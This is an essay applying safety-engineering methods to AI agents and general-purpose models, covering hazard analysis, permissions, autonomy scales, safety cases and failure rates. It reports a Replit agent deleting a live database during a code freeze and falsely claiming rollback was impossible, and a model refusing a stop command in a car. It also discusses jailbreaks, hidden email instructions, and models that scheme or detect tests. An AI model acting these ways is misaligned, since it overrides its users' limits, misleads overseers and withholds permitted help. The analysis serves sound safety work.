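Padding and force limits can't stop a household robot from bringing someone the wrong tablets, because the mistake lies in what the robot chose to do. An AI agent makes the same kind of mistake when it edits the wrong record. The engineering methods that deal with choices therefore have the best chance of working for both. To see which ones do, suppose a company gives an AI agent write access to its customer database so that it can correct addresses, merge duplicate accounts and record cancellations.

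### A database deleted during a code freeze

A similar failure occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had told it not to change any code without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

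The agent was also wrong about the damage. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier version, wouldn't work. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back, according to the engineer Vanlightly. AI Incident Database's *Replit* still lists "significant data loss", which describes the deletion better than the final outcome, and adds that the false answer delayed recovery.

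Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, a better rollback system, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These measures change the software around the model, not the model itself. During the incident, no part had broken, and the database had carried out a valid command. In a car, ISO 21448 would cover this kind of failure, in which a system misjudges a situation without any fault.

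### What could go wrong, and how badly?

Engineers at chemical plants look for hazards using a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they go through a list of guidewords and ask how each flow of material could depart from the plan. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests adapting HAZOP to AI. Four of the HAZOP guidewords suit the database agent with hardly any changes.

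| Guideword | Chemical plant | Database agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | Nothing flows when it should | A customer cancels, and the agent doesn't record it |
| Commission | Something flows when it shouldn't | The agent deletes an account nobody mentioned |
| Too much | The flow is too great | A correction for one customer changes every customer |
| Other than | The wrong substance flows | The agent edits someone else with the same name |

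Guidewords help analysts find departures from the plan, but the plan itself may be harmful. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe if it does what people intend. An agent told to delete inactive customers' records could follow the instruction perfectly and erase the records of people still waiting for a refund. Khlaaf also warns against borrowing methods designed for random hardware failures.

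The next step in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in cars, is to score each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability. All three scores need new definitions for the database agent.

Khlaaf's four severity categories cover more than injuries. "Catastrophic" harms include death and significant loss of systems or assets. "Critical" harms include serious errors that affect many people, and "major" harms include serious errors that affect a few. "Minor" harms have no long-term effect.

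An agent's exposure depends largely on the permissions the company gives it, whereas a car's depends on where and when people drive. An agent that can't delete anything has no exposure to mistaken deletions. Removing a permission is usually the cheapest remedy, and Replit's separation of databases works in this way. For the permissions that remain, the number of requests matters a great deal. An agent that handles 20,000 requests a day and gets one in 100,000 wrong will make a mistake every five days on average.

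When assessing controllability, the company can't count on a person reacting in time, because an agent can delete a database before anyone has finished reading the command. The company should instead ask whether it can undo the change and how soon it would notice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts an agent that commits code to a repository, where a mistake is reversible because the old version is kept, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, where a mistake may not be reversible.

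How quickly a company detects a harmful change matters even when the change is reversible. Replit's rollback discards everything that happened after the chosen checkpoint. If staff and customers make 500 legitimate changes an hour and the company notices the problem after six hours, such a rollback will erase 3,000 of them. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and notices on day 45, it has no clean copy to restore.

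The table below borrows the addition rule from ISO 26262, with Khlaaf's "catastrophic" as severity 3 and "critical" as 2. The scores are illustrative.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deletes the database and its only backups | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
| The agent deletes the database, but tested backups exist elsewhere | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | B |
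| The agent mixes up customers' details for months | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 | C |

If a company has good backups, an obvious data deletion gets a lower risk level than an error nobody notices. A company that planned only for another deletion like the Replit incident would probably miss this.

It is less clear how the company should use the level. Carmakers use it to decide how rigorously to develop their software, but Khlaaf points out that many of the usual techniques, such as mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, don't transfer to learned models, because a model's design specifies how it learns but not what it learns. The level can still apply to the conventional software around the model, including permission checks, backups and alarms.

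### Fencing the agent in

Khlaaf proposed extending the operational design domain from cars to AI in general, with categories such as the application, the users and the assets at stake. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) say a company must state each agent's operational design domain, its level of autonomy, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls that contain it. They add the last three because agents can do far more than carry passengers.

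A domain for the database agent might look like this.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | Look up a customer, edit one record, merge two accounts | Free-form database commands |
| Data | Customer records, up to 50 changes an hour | Payment details and backups |
| Users | Support staff who have signed in | Anyone who hides instructions in an email |
| Conditions | The last backup is under an hour old | Code freezes and database upgrades |

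Lemkin's code freeze was a limit of this kind, but it existed only as an instruction to the model, which is a weak way to enforce a limit. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested 20 open-weight models that were told to stick to a particular purpose, and they often failed to refuse requests outside it. Newer models may well do better, but the company still relies on the model to comply.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) proposes symbolic guardrails, which are explicit rules that ordinary software can check, for agents with a specific job. These agents are easier to keep within their intended domain than cars are. A car can leave its domain in the middle of a trip, but a company controls every connection between its agent and its database. If the agent's account has no permission to delete records, the database will reject a delete command regardless of why the agent issued it.

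Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do by mistake, but doesn't improve its choices. For example, a database can check that the agent is allowed to edit an address, but not that the address belongs to the right Maria Garcia.

Hsu and colleagues want each part of the description to be a claim an auditor could prove false. The list of actions is false if the agent's account permits anything on the forbidden list. The description of the controls is false if any control it lists is missing from the running system. An auditor can check both without understanding the model, which is a big advantage over most ways of assessing AI. Each description covers one deployment, with a particular model version, set of tools and set of passwords, and changing any of these can invalidate it.

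### Halt, roll back, hand over

Software needs its own version of a car's minimal risk condition. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes a rollback to a stable state, and *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) proposes a verified fallback that doesn't use AI.

For the database agent, the company could set alarms for events such as a burst of changes or an overdue backup. When one goes off, three things should happen:

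1. **Halt.** A separate program withdraws the agent's permission to write. It also cancels any unfinished transaction, which is a group of changes that the database either completes or discards as a whole.
2. **Roll back.** The program uses the database's log to reverse the agent's recent changes and keeps those made by customers and staff.
3. **Hand over.** A member of staff receives the log and the list of unfinished requests.

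None of these steps relies on the agent's account of what it did. Lemkin would not have recovered the data if he had relied on that account.

Halting can also do harm. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that a minimal risk condition doesn't count as a safe state if its risk is above the accepted limit. Suppose the agent refunds a customer through a payment company and halts before recording the refund. The next person to open the request may refund the customer again. A rollback also can't recall an email or parcel that has already been sent.

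Some tasks can't wait for a person. Hsu and colleagues give the example of software that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. If it halts, the bank must either let every fraudulent payment through or leave customers unable to pay. A better fallback would be a simple set of fixed rules, including a low spending limit, that the bank could test in advance.

The worst case may be a large number of agents halting together. The automation researcher Missy Cummings recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's cars waiting for their remote operators, and the waiting cars gridlocked the city. If the database agents halted with 2,000 requests open, ten staff spending five minutes on each would need nearly 17 hours to clear them. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* therefore allows a system to work without continuous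 supervision only if the organisation can handle the cases the system passes back.

### Borrowing the SAE levels

Several researchers have proposed levels of autonomy for agents, many modelled on the SAE levels for cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Hsu and colleagues define five tiers, which would apply to the database agent as follows.

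| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over if it can't continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Suggests a change, which a person makes | The person is already doing the work |
| T1 | Makes a single change when a person asks | The person |
| T2 | Works through a whole request, but a person approves each change | The person |
| T3 | Handles requests alone and asks for help when unsure | The person, after a handover |
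| T4 | Works without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, which moves to a tested safe state |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE scale more directly, with levels from no autonomy to full autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these and other scales.

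Levels on different autonomy scales don't match. An agent that plans its own work and asks a person to approve each change is at T2 on Hsu and colleagues' scale but roughly at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. At level 4 on the SAE scale, no human needs to be available. A manager who buys a "level 4" agent could therefore be badly wrong about whether anyone checks its work, so the industry should settle on one scale before these levels appear in contracts or laws.

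Experience with cars is probably more useful than the numbering of the levels. *Defining AI-Native Systems* calls SAE level 2 the worst arrangement, because the automation works well enough that the human stops watching. The equivalent for the database agent is T2. If an employee approves 400 changes a day and one in 2,000 is wrong, a wrong one appears about every five days, and few people would still be reading carefully by then. Hsu and colleagues would reject a claim to T2 if the logs showed that employees were approving changes without really checking them. A company could also add harmless wrong changes to the queue and count how many its staff catch.

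Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy it may have. The developer would have to renew the certificate after significant changes, such as adding a tool that can alter a database. Like type approval for cars, this scheme is hard to apply to products that are updated often. UN rules for cars address the problem by requiring an assessment of how the company manages changes as well as of the product, and certification of agents would probably need to do the same.

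An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor measure of how much damage it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate potential damage separately, by how much the agent can change and whether it acts in a simulation, through people or on physical objects. The database agent doesn't fit neatly into any of these environments because it alters real accounts without going through a person or acting on anything physical.

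### Models without a domain

The company defined a domain for its database agent, but a general-purpose model has no such limit, and Khlaaf argues that the number of applications makes its risks intractable. Guidewords are also harder to apply to general-purpose models. McDermid and colleagues admit that "deviation" works best for systems with a narrow purpose, because engineers can then say what the system is deviating from.

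Carmakers face a milder form of this problem when they develop a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into, which ISO 26262 permits. McDermid and colleagues describe an electric motor that might drive a single wheel or a whole axle. Although the motor had only a handful of uses, analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A home robot that can supposedly help with almost anything comes closer to the problem with general-purpose models, but its body still limits what it can do.

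### Harm that passes through people

In October 2026, eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for different ages.

These are allegations, but they reveal a difficulty for hazard analysis. When an AI system acts only through a person's decisions, that person is normally a safeguard because they can check or ignore its advice. An engineer might therefore score the hazard as easy to control. But if a long conversation feeds someone's delusions, it also weakens the judgement they need to protect themselves. A score based on a healthy adult would understate the risk to that person, just as a robot's force limit based on an adult would understate the risk to a toddler.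 Developers should therefore score such hazards for the most vulnerable people likely to use the product.

Cars and robots have milder versions of this problem, such as drivers who stop watching the road and frail people who learn to lean on a robot's arm. A crash or a fall makes the harm visible, but a chatbot's developer may never find out what someone did after the conversation ended.

Some users also want to cause harm. Hazard analysis mostly treats dangerous conditions as arising by chance, but attackers look for them. A weakness that affects one request in a million stops being rare once someone publishes it. The restrictions on the database agent still work well here. If a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to export everyone's details, the agent can't comply without an export tool.

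This protection doesn't cover harm that happens elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that a phishing email may be an ordinary email with a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never sees, so the model can't tell a fraudster's request from a marketing department's. People can try to trick a robotaxi too, but a car can help a criminal in far fewer ways than a general-purpose model can.

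### Failing together, and how badly

Seven Waymos drove between the cones on the same day because they shared a defect. The problem is more serious for AI agents because one model may be used in products from many companies, and nobody can withdraw all of them at once. It also happens within a single company. According to Hsu and colleagues, 20,000 employees of the bank BNY build agents on one internal platform. If a template on such a platform gave agents too many permissions, every agent built from it would have the fault, but their individual assessments would not show it. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose that the platform have its own description, including a limit on what any agent can do. A breach of that limit would invalidate the description of every agent that relied on it.

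Companies sometimes use a second model to check the first. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. If the agent misreads an ambiguous request, a checker built on the same model may well misread it the same way. A fixed limit of 50 changes an hour is much cruder, but it still applies when both models misread the request.

Severity is the least settled of the three scores. Khlaaf puts death in the same category as significant loss of systems or assets, so a suicide and a lost database could get the same score. Most people would object to that, but there is no agreed alternative. Khlaaf's scale also has no category for anything worse. McDermid and colleagues describe frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI use to assess whether their models could help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. McDermid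 and colleagues compare such dangers to an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts the fuel and hydraulic lines. Engineers analyse that kind of failure separately because its effects are so wide.

The scoring rule for cars handles these dangers badly. A pandemic would get the highest severity score, 3. With the lowest exposure score above zero and the worst controllability score, it would total 7 and be rated level A, two levels below the muddled customer records. The rule works tolerably for cars because a single crash can kill only a limited number of people. A coordinated attack on a fleet might kill more, but it would still be much smaller than a pandemic.

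### Should the duties fall on the application or the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. One exception is sexual imagery of children, which models should refuse to produce in any context. For misuse, they would put most defences where the harm happens, such as email scanners that catch phishing. They accept that their argument applies less strongly to accidents. Dobbe reaches a similar conclusion using system safety, and calls for a hazard analysis that covers the context of use as well as the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to blanket rules and says the best place to intervene depends on the case.

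Replit's repairs support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because all of them changed the application. But a small experiment in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* shows that an application's builder can't fix everything. The researchers connected four language models to Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns spoken commands into driving actions, and gave each model 30 commands. With GPT-5.2, the whole process took 3.1 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel 43 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took more than 100 seconds.

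When the driver said "Stop here please", the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, replied that it couldn't assist with that request. Refusing is usually a safe failure in a chat window, but not in a moving car. In another run, Claude Opus 4.5 selected a lane change even though speech recognition had returned nothing. As the researchers say, thirty commands are far too few to estimate how often these failures happen. Newer models may also behave differently. A carmaker could find these problems by testing, but it has little control over the training that produced them.

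McDermid and colleagues would split the work among model developers, application builders and regulators. Model developers would describe the general ways their models fail, such as performing poorly on inputs unlike their training data. Application builders would work out what those failures mean in practice, for example whether a car trained on French roads would misread German signs. Existing regulators would continue to oversee AI in their own industries. National AI regulators would handle direct uses of general-purpose models and risks that cross industries, such as every transport booking system failing together.

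Cummings, who advised the American road safety regulator, thinks experience with driverless cars already provides the main lessons. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Cummings argues that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, needs constant maintenance, and affects the systems around it, so regulators should set operating boundaries and issue permits rather than leave companies to police themselves. Most of this has held up well. Cummings also wrote in 2023 that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you, but plaintiffs in the state lawsuits now dispute that contrast.

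OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT and runs the application, so it would carry the duties under either approach. The choice matters much more to the company with the customer database, which buys its model from someone else. That company can restrict permissions, keep backups and test its handover, but it can't retrain a model that gives false accounts of its own work. A law that placed every duty on the application would therefore make the company responsible for a fault it can't correct.

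## Can a convincing safety case be written for a general-purpose AI model?

The company with the customer database needs the model's developer to show that the model is safe enough. Engineers in several industries would do this with a safety case, like the one UL 4600 requires for driverless cars, and AI developers have started to use the same method. They have argued fairly persuasively that a weak model couldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe. That argument stops working as models improve, and the arguments that would have to replace it rest on much weaker evidence.

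### From a reactor fire to AI models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how other British industries adopted them after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion in 1988 and the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017. Regulators set the goals, and each operator had to explain how it would meet them. This approach suited industries that changed faster than officials could write rules.

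Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation, and that a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. An official review highlighted this danger after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

Two papers helped bring the idea to advanced AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into categories. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a case needs a scope (which model, which users, for how long), an objective (how much risk is acceptable), arguments and evidence. The UK government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made safety cases part of its research programme the same year.

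Most of this work is about catastrophes. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples. A model could therefore have an excellent safety case of this kind and still give individual users dangerous medical advice.

### What a developer can argue

| Argument | Claim | Main evidence | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | It fails tests of the necessary skills, even after training on them | The tests didn't bring out everything the model can do |
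| Safeguards | The model has the skills, but people can't misuse them | Expert testers can't get past its refusals, filters and monitoring | Users find a way that the testers missed |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended | Good behaviour in a wide range of tests, ideally with an understanding of how the model works inside | The model behaves differently outside the tests |

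Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability first and on trustworthiness much later. They class safeguards as "control", a category that also covers restrictions on a model that might itself work against its developer. Their last category is deference, in which people rely on another AI system's judgement that a model is safe. Someone would first have to show that this other system is trustworthy.

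A safeguard argument requires testers to try at least as hard as attackers will. If 100 million people use a model and one in 10,000 of them spends an hour looking for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions), they spend 10,000 hours in total, about as much as five full-time testers work in a year. A single success can then spread online. Habli and colleagues cite a test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the American and British AI safety institutes. The American results showed that jailbreaks could get the model to assist with potentially harmful requests. Newer models may be harder to trick, but their developers still have to match the effort of many users.

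Trustworthiness is even harder to establish by testing. A dangerous input may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear among millions of users. A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's diesel software did. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect developers to need evidence about how a model works internally, which developers didn't yet have in 2024.

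### An inability argument as a claim tree

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. Some of them worked at the UK institute. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
CLAIM: The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk
|
+-- CLAIM 1: No unacceptable risk from known kinds of attack
|   |
|   ARGUMENT: If the model can't help with the easiest
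|   |         harmful attacks, it can't help with harder ones
|   |
|   +-- CLAIM 1a: Helping a technical non-expert attack
|   |             critical infrastructure is one of the easiest
|   |     EVIDENCE: earlier research; expert advice
|   |
|   +-- CLAIM 1b: A model that can do this can also do
|   |             certain hacking exercises
|   |     EVIDENCE: expert advice; trials with people
|   |
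|   +-- CLAIM 1c: The model can't bring a non-expert up to
|   |             apprentice level on those exercises
|   |     EVIDENCE: automated tests; trials with people
|   |
|   +-- CLAIM 1d: The tests brought out the model's full ability
|         EVIDENCE: records of good testing practice
|
+-- CLAIM 2: No unacceptable risk from new kinds of attack
      EVIDENCE: monitoring after release; a procedure for
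                revising the case; a plan for responding
```

The exercises stand in for real attacks, which would be too dangerous to test. If claim 1b is true, a model that fails the exercises can't help with the attack, but one that passes may still lack other skills the attack requires. A developer can therefore become unable to use this argument well before the model is dangerous.

Claim 1c is the branch that weakens as models improve. The template dates from 2024, and the claim would probably be false for one of today's strongest models. Clymer and colleagues predicted this problem, since they expected any AI able to automate half of all cognitive work to have some of the dangerous abilities too. Developers can make the claim hold for longer by showing that a model also fails much easier versions of the exercises. A sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvements in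 the prompts and software around the model, plus some further training, and requires the developer to write a new case once those allowances run out.

Claim 1d is also difficult, because a model may have abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on human demonstrations of the task and testing it again. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability, but the demonstrations may have been too few, or the model may be able to do the task in a different way.

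In May 2025, Anthropic in effect switched from an inability argument to a safeguard argument with Claude Opus 4. The company said it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would significantly help someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It added stronger safeguards without having established that the model was dangerous.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a much stronger inability argument. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This follows from the design, and operators can't change it however they use the controls. The evidence that an AI model can't do something comes only from tests, and a better prompt may show that it can.

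### What engineers of critical systems expect

Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps in engineering a critical system such as an autopilot. Engineers describe its environment, state what it should do, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, and check that these deal with every hazard. They then specify how the system will work and verify that the finished product meets the requirements. The safety case comes last and brings the results together. Developers of general-purpose models have very little to bring together because they struggle with the earlier steps. The first five are hard because developers don't know how people will use the model, and the next two are hard because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works.

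Bloomfield and Rushby worry that AI assurance may address the wrong risks, because they think companies concentrate too much on malicious users of future systems. Even without malice, AI that is merely good enough could put people out of work, lower the quality of what people produce and spread mediocre information. Since they wrote this in 2024, stronger models have made misuse less hypothetical, but these everyday risks remain.

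They also consider the usual techniques too weak, because random testing and attacks by expert testers provide "very low confidence". Suppose a model fails all 40 hacking exercises in a test. By the rule of three, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it would succeed at fewer than about 7.5 per cent of similar exercises. The developer wants to make a much more useful claim, that the model can't help anyone break into a power station. Aviation engineers can use accepted theories that connect certain test results to properties of the software, but AI developers have no equivalent. More effort with the same techniques won't be enough for the most extreme risks.

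Finally, developers may fail to communicate their claims. Safety cases are often very long, so Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to give users a short statement of why a system is safe and where they can use it. The database company would probably find such a statement more useful than a long argument about bioweapons.

### Safe because the tests found nothing?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have misunderstood what safety cases are for. Engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system, so a hazard they find early can still change the design. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, Feakins and colleagues write, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The AI proposals mostly concern whether a finished model is safe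 to release.

This is a fair criticism of Clymer and Goemans and their colleagues, who concentrate on release decisions. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend sketching the safety case before training starts and updating it after release. Feakins and colleagues also think safety cases should stay flexible, so they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators turn parts of safety cases into fixed rules. That objection is weaker, since the EU already combines fixed tests with a safety case for driverless cars.

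Feakins and colleagues offer their own worked example, whose main claim is that an advanced AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact in a stated context. The example covers two hazards, one of which is that the model gives people material about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they argue that the developer has sufficient controls during development, at release and afterwards.

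| Control | Evidence the developer would supply |
| --- | --- |
| Remove weapons-related material from the training data | X% fewer harmful outputs than earlier models |
| Train the model not to reveal what it has still learned | X% less weapons-related output |
| Set written rules for the model | More than X hours of expert attacks before a jailbreak works |
| Check users' identities and restrict access | Records showing that only identified organisations can retrain the model |
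| Monitor outputs after release | X% success in controlling harmful behaviour |

The other hazard is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. The example offers two published definitions to choose from, which shows how unsettled the idea is. The evidence would include tests of whether the model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers, and a search of its internal workings for signs that it knows when it is being tested. Feakins and colleagues also cite work in which OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research used extra training to cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A model that had merely become better at recognising tests could show a similar improvement, so the internal evidence matters a great deal.

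The example is a good guide to organising a case, but it leaves all the percentages blank and gives no minimum values for them. It also doesn't show how the controls combine, which matters because the same disguised request might get past both the refusals and the monitoring.

### The BIG argument

Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote that criticism, also led work on the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, an attempt to join the two traditions. Developers weigh safety against values such as privacy and fairness, connect the technical evidence to its social setting, and ground the whole case in established methods such as hazard analysis. In the top layer of the argument, they examine who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. Below it are a safety argument for the whole system and separate arguments for the AI models inside it.

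Habli and colleagues illustrate the approach with a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm the patient. The first version of the model recommended large changes in 35 per cent of cases, while doctors made them in 3 per cent of the same cases. Researchers added a penalty for large changes during training and altered the information the model used, which reduced its rate to 8 per cent. This is still well above the doctors' rate, but a reader of the safety case can trace the link between the risk to patients and the model's training, and see how much the changes helped.

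For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues redraw the scheme of Clymer and colleagues in safety engineers' notation. For each dangerous ability, the developer argues either that it can't lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues accept that some behaviour, such as hiding abilities during tests, is worrying in any setting, so a developer must prove some things before anyone has chosen an application.

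This is a sensible way to divide the work, but unlike the sepsis researchers, a hospital that bought a general-purpose model couldn't change how the model learned. The BIG argument shows where the supplier's evidence belongs in the hospital's safety case, but the hospital can't use it to force the supplier to provide any.

### Can developers answer the objections?

A developer usually writes a safety case because it wants to release the model, which makes confirmation bias likely. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. Clymer and colleagues would have outside experts present a "risk case" against the model to the regulator. Feakins and colleagues reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence has already rejected risk cases. But they also note that risk cases were first proposed as a replacement for safety cases, so the ministry's rejection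 is weak evidence against using both. An outside team with enough money and access to the model would be a much better safeguard than asking developers to question their own arguments.

Researchers also haven't agreed on how much evidence is enough. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits because nobody can yet measure such risks reliably. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British principle that a company should reduce risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This works for a chemical plant, but if the possible harm is human extinction, hardly any cost is disproportionate, so a developer can't use the principle to decide when to stop.

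Independent assessors are scarce because much of the expertise is inside the companies. Buhl and colleagues note that an ethics board may be more independent than an internal safety team but have less time and less experience with the models. Regulators may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract specialists. Buhl and colleagues suggest that review bodies start by giving advice and gain decision-making powers later. This would give assessors practice, but they couldn't stop a release in the meantime.

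The hardest objection to answer concerns unknown hazards. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover a model's abilities after training it, and that suppliers may update a model without telling the companies that use it. Claim 2 in the cyber template is meant to cover surprises through monitoring and revision. Feakins and colleagues object that it gives no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. That argument matters because monitoring is sufficient only if someone notices the harm early and can still limit it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded. Goemans and colleagues accept that openly released models need more foresight.

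### What developers have published

Developers publish system cards, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5 (2025) and Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which report a model's test results and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think that such documents arguably already make inability arguments, but readers have to work out how the results support a conclusion. Companies also publish safety frameworks, such as version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), which sets the ability levels at which a model needs stronger measures and provides for safety cases. A safety case would have to apply this company-wide plan to one model and justify where the levels are set.

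Habli and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing preliminary safety cases. These were sketches from late 2024 for a hypothetical future model, so they contained arguments but no evidence about a real model.

Anthropic came closer in October 2025 with a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4. The company gave its reasons and evidence for concluding that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasoning. Anthropic published a similar report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

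Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, prefers risk reports to safety cases because he thinks safety cases encourage poor reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case also involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The two documents can contain much the same material, but someone writing a risk report sets out to estimate the danger, while someone writing a safety case sets out to show that it is acceptable. Greenblatt's preference is reasonable because confirmation bias is a serious problem.

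For sabotage alone, the 2025 report contains most of what Buhl and colleagues ask for, including a clear conclusion and an argument that outsiders can challenge. But it appeared five months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale, too late to influence the model's release or design. It also wouldn't help the database company much, because an agent is far more likely to edit the wrong Maria Garcia's address than to sabotage the company.

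## Can the reliability of a digital AI system be measured like a crash rate?

The database company mainly wants to know how often its agent will edit the wrong record. Waymo can give such a rate for its cars, such as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, because crashes are easy to recognise and the cars log every mile. For an AI agent, someone first has to decide what counts as a failure and what to divide the failures by.

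### What replaces the mile?

Suppose the agent handles 600,000 requests in a month and makes six harmful edits. Each request takes the agent 12 seconds and five tool calls (commands to other programs, such as a customer search), and would take an employee three minutes. These invented figures show how much the rate of harmful edits depends on the unit used to measure it.

| Unit | Total in the month | One harmful edit in every |
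| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 600,000 | 100,000 requests |
| Tool calls | 3 million | 500,000 tool calls |
| Hours the agent runs | 2,000 | 333 hours |
| Hours of human work it replaces | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The agent's supplier would probably advertise the error rate per tool call. A robot engineer would notice the rate per running hour, because even the lowest performance level for a robot's stop button allows only one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours. Some rates can also improve without the agent becoming any safer. If an update doubled the number of tool calls, the error rate per call would halve even if the agent still made six harmful edits a month.

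Requests are the best unit for this agent because each one is a chance to get a customer's record wrong. The company should still sort them by type, since merging two accounts is riskier than correcting a postcode. Choosing a unit is harder for chatbots. A conversation is a reasonable unit for counting wrong drug doses, but a delusion may build up over weeks of conversations, so it would make more sense to count such harms per thousand users per month.

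Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that the usual engineering definition of reliability doesn't yet transfer to AI agents, because it depends on stated requirements and conditions. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it isn't clear what counts as a failure. Nobody knows the full mix of requests and websites an agent will encounter, and its surroundings keep changing. These are strong objections to any single failure rate for a general-purpose model. They are weaker for the database agent, because the company can define a failure as any change the customer didn't ask for and get the mix of requests from its own logs.

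### Ten thousand tests without a harmful act

The rule of three works for AI agents as it does for cars. If an agent gets through 10,000 independent tests without a harmful act, its true rate of harmful acts could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million tasks a day would produce 3,000 harmful acts a day. The real number may be far lower, but 10,000 tests are too few to show that.

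The developer would need 30 million tests without a harmful act to bring the limit down to one a day. If each test takes 12 seconds, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in just over four days, whereas Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars would need 12.5 years to drive their 275 million miles.

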